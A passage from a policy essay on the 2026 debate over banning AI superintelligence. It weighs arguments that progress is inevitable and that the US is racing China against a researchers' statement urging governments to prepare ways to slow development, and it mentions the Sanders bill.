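Other opponents used the inevitability claim. In *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Raus (2026) wrote that AI will become more capable "whether Washington is prepared for it or not". Earlier in the same column, he warned that a ban would stop AI models from improving. The two statements are consistent only if he meant that American progress would stop and Chinese progress would not. Daniel Castro, president of a technology policy think tank, made this argument directly in a quotation in RedState's *Sanders' Gift to Beijing* (2026). He said that China would be unlikely to stop if the United States did. This is a reason to doubt a ban in one country, but not to think that an agreement between countries must fail.

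People inside the companies drew a different conclusion from the same competition. In July more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a statement asking governments to prepare ways to slow AI development, in case automated research began to move faster than institutions could oversee it. Leo Gao of OpenAI explained that governments should get ready to act because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Vinge had used almost the same observation in 1993 to argue that no government could prevent the Singularity. The Sanders bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but it had not become law by early December 2026.
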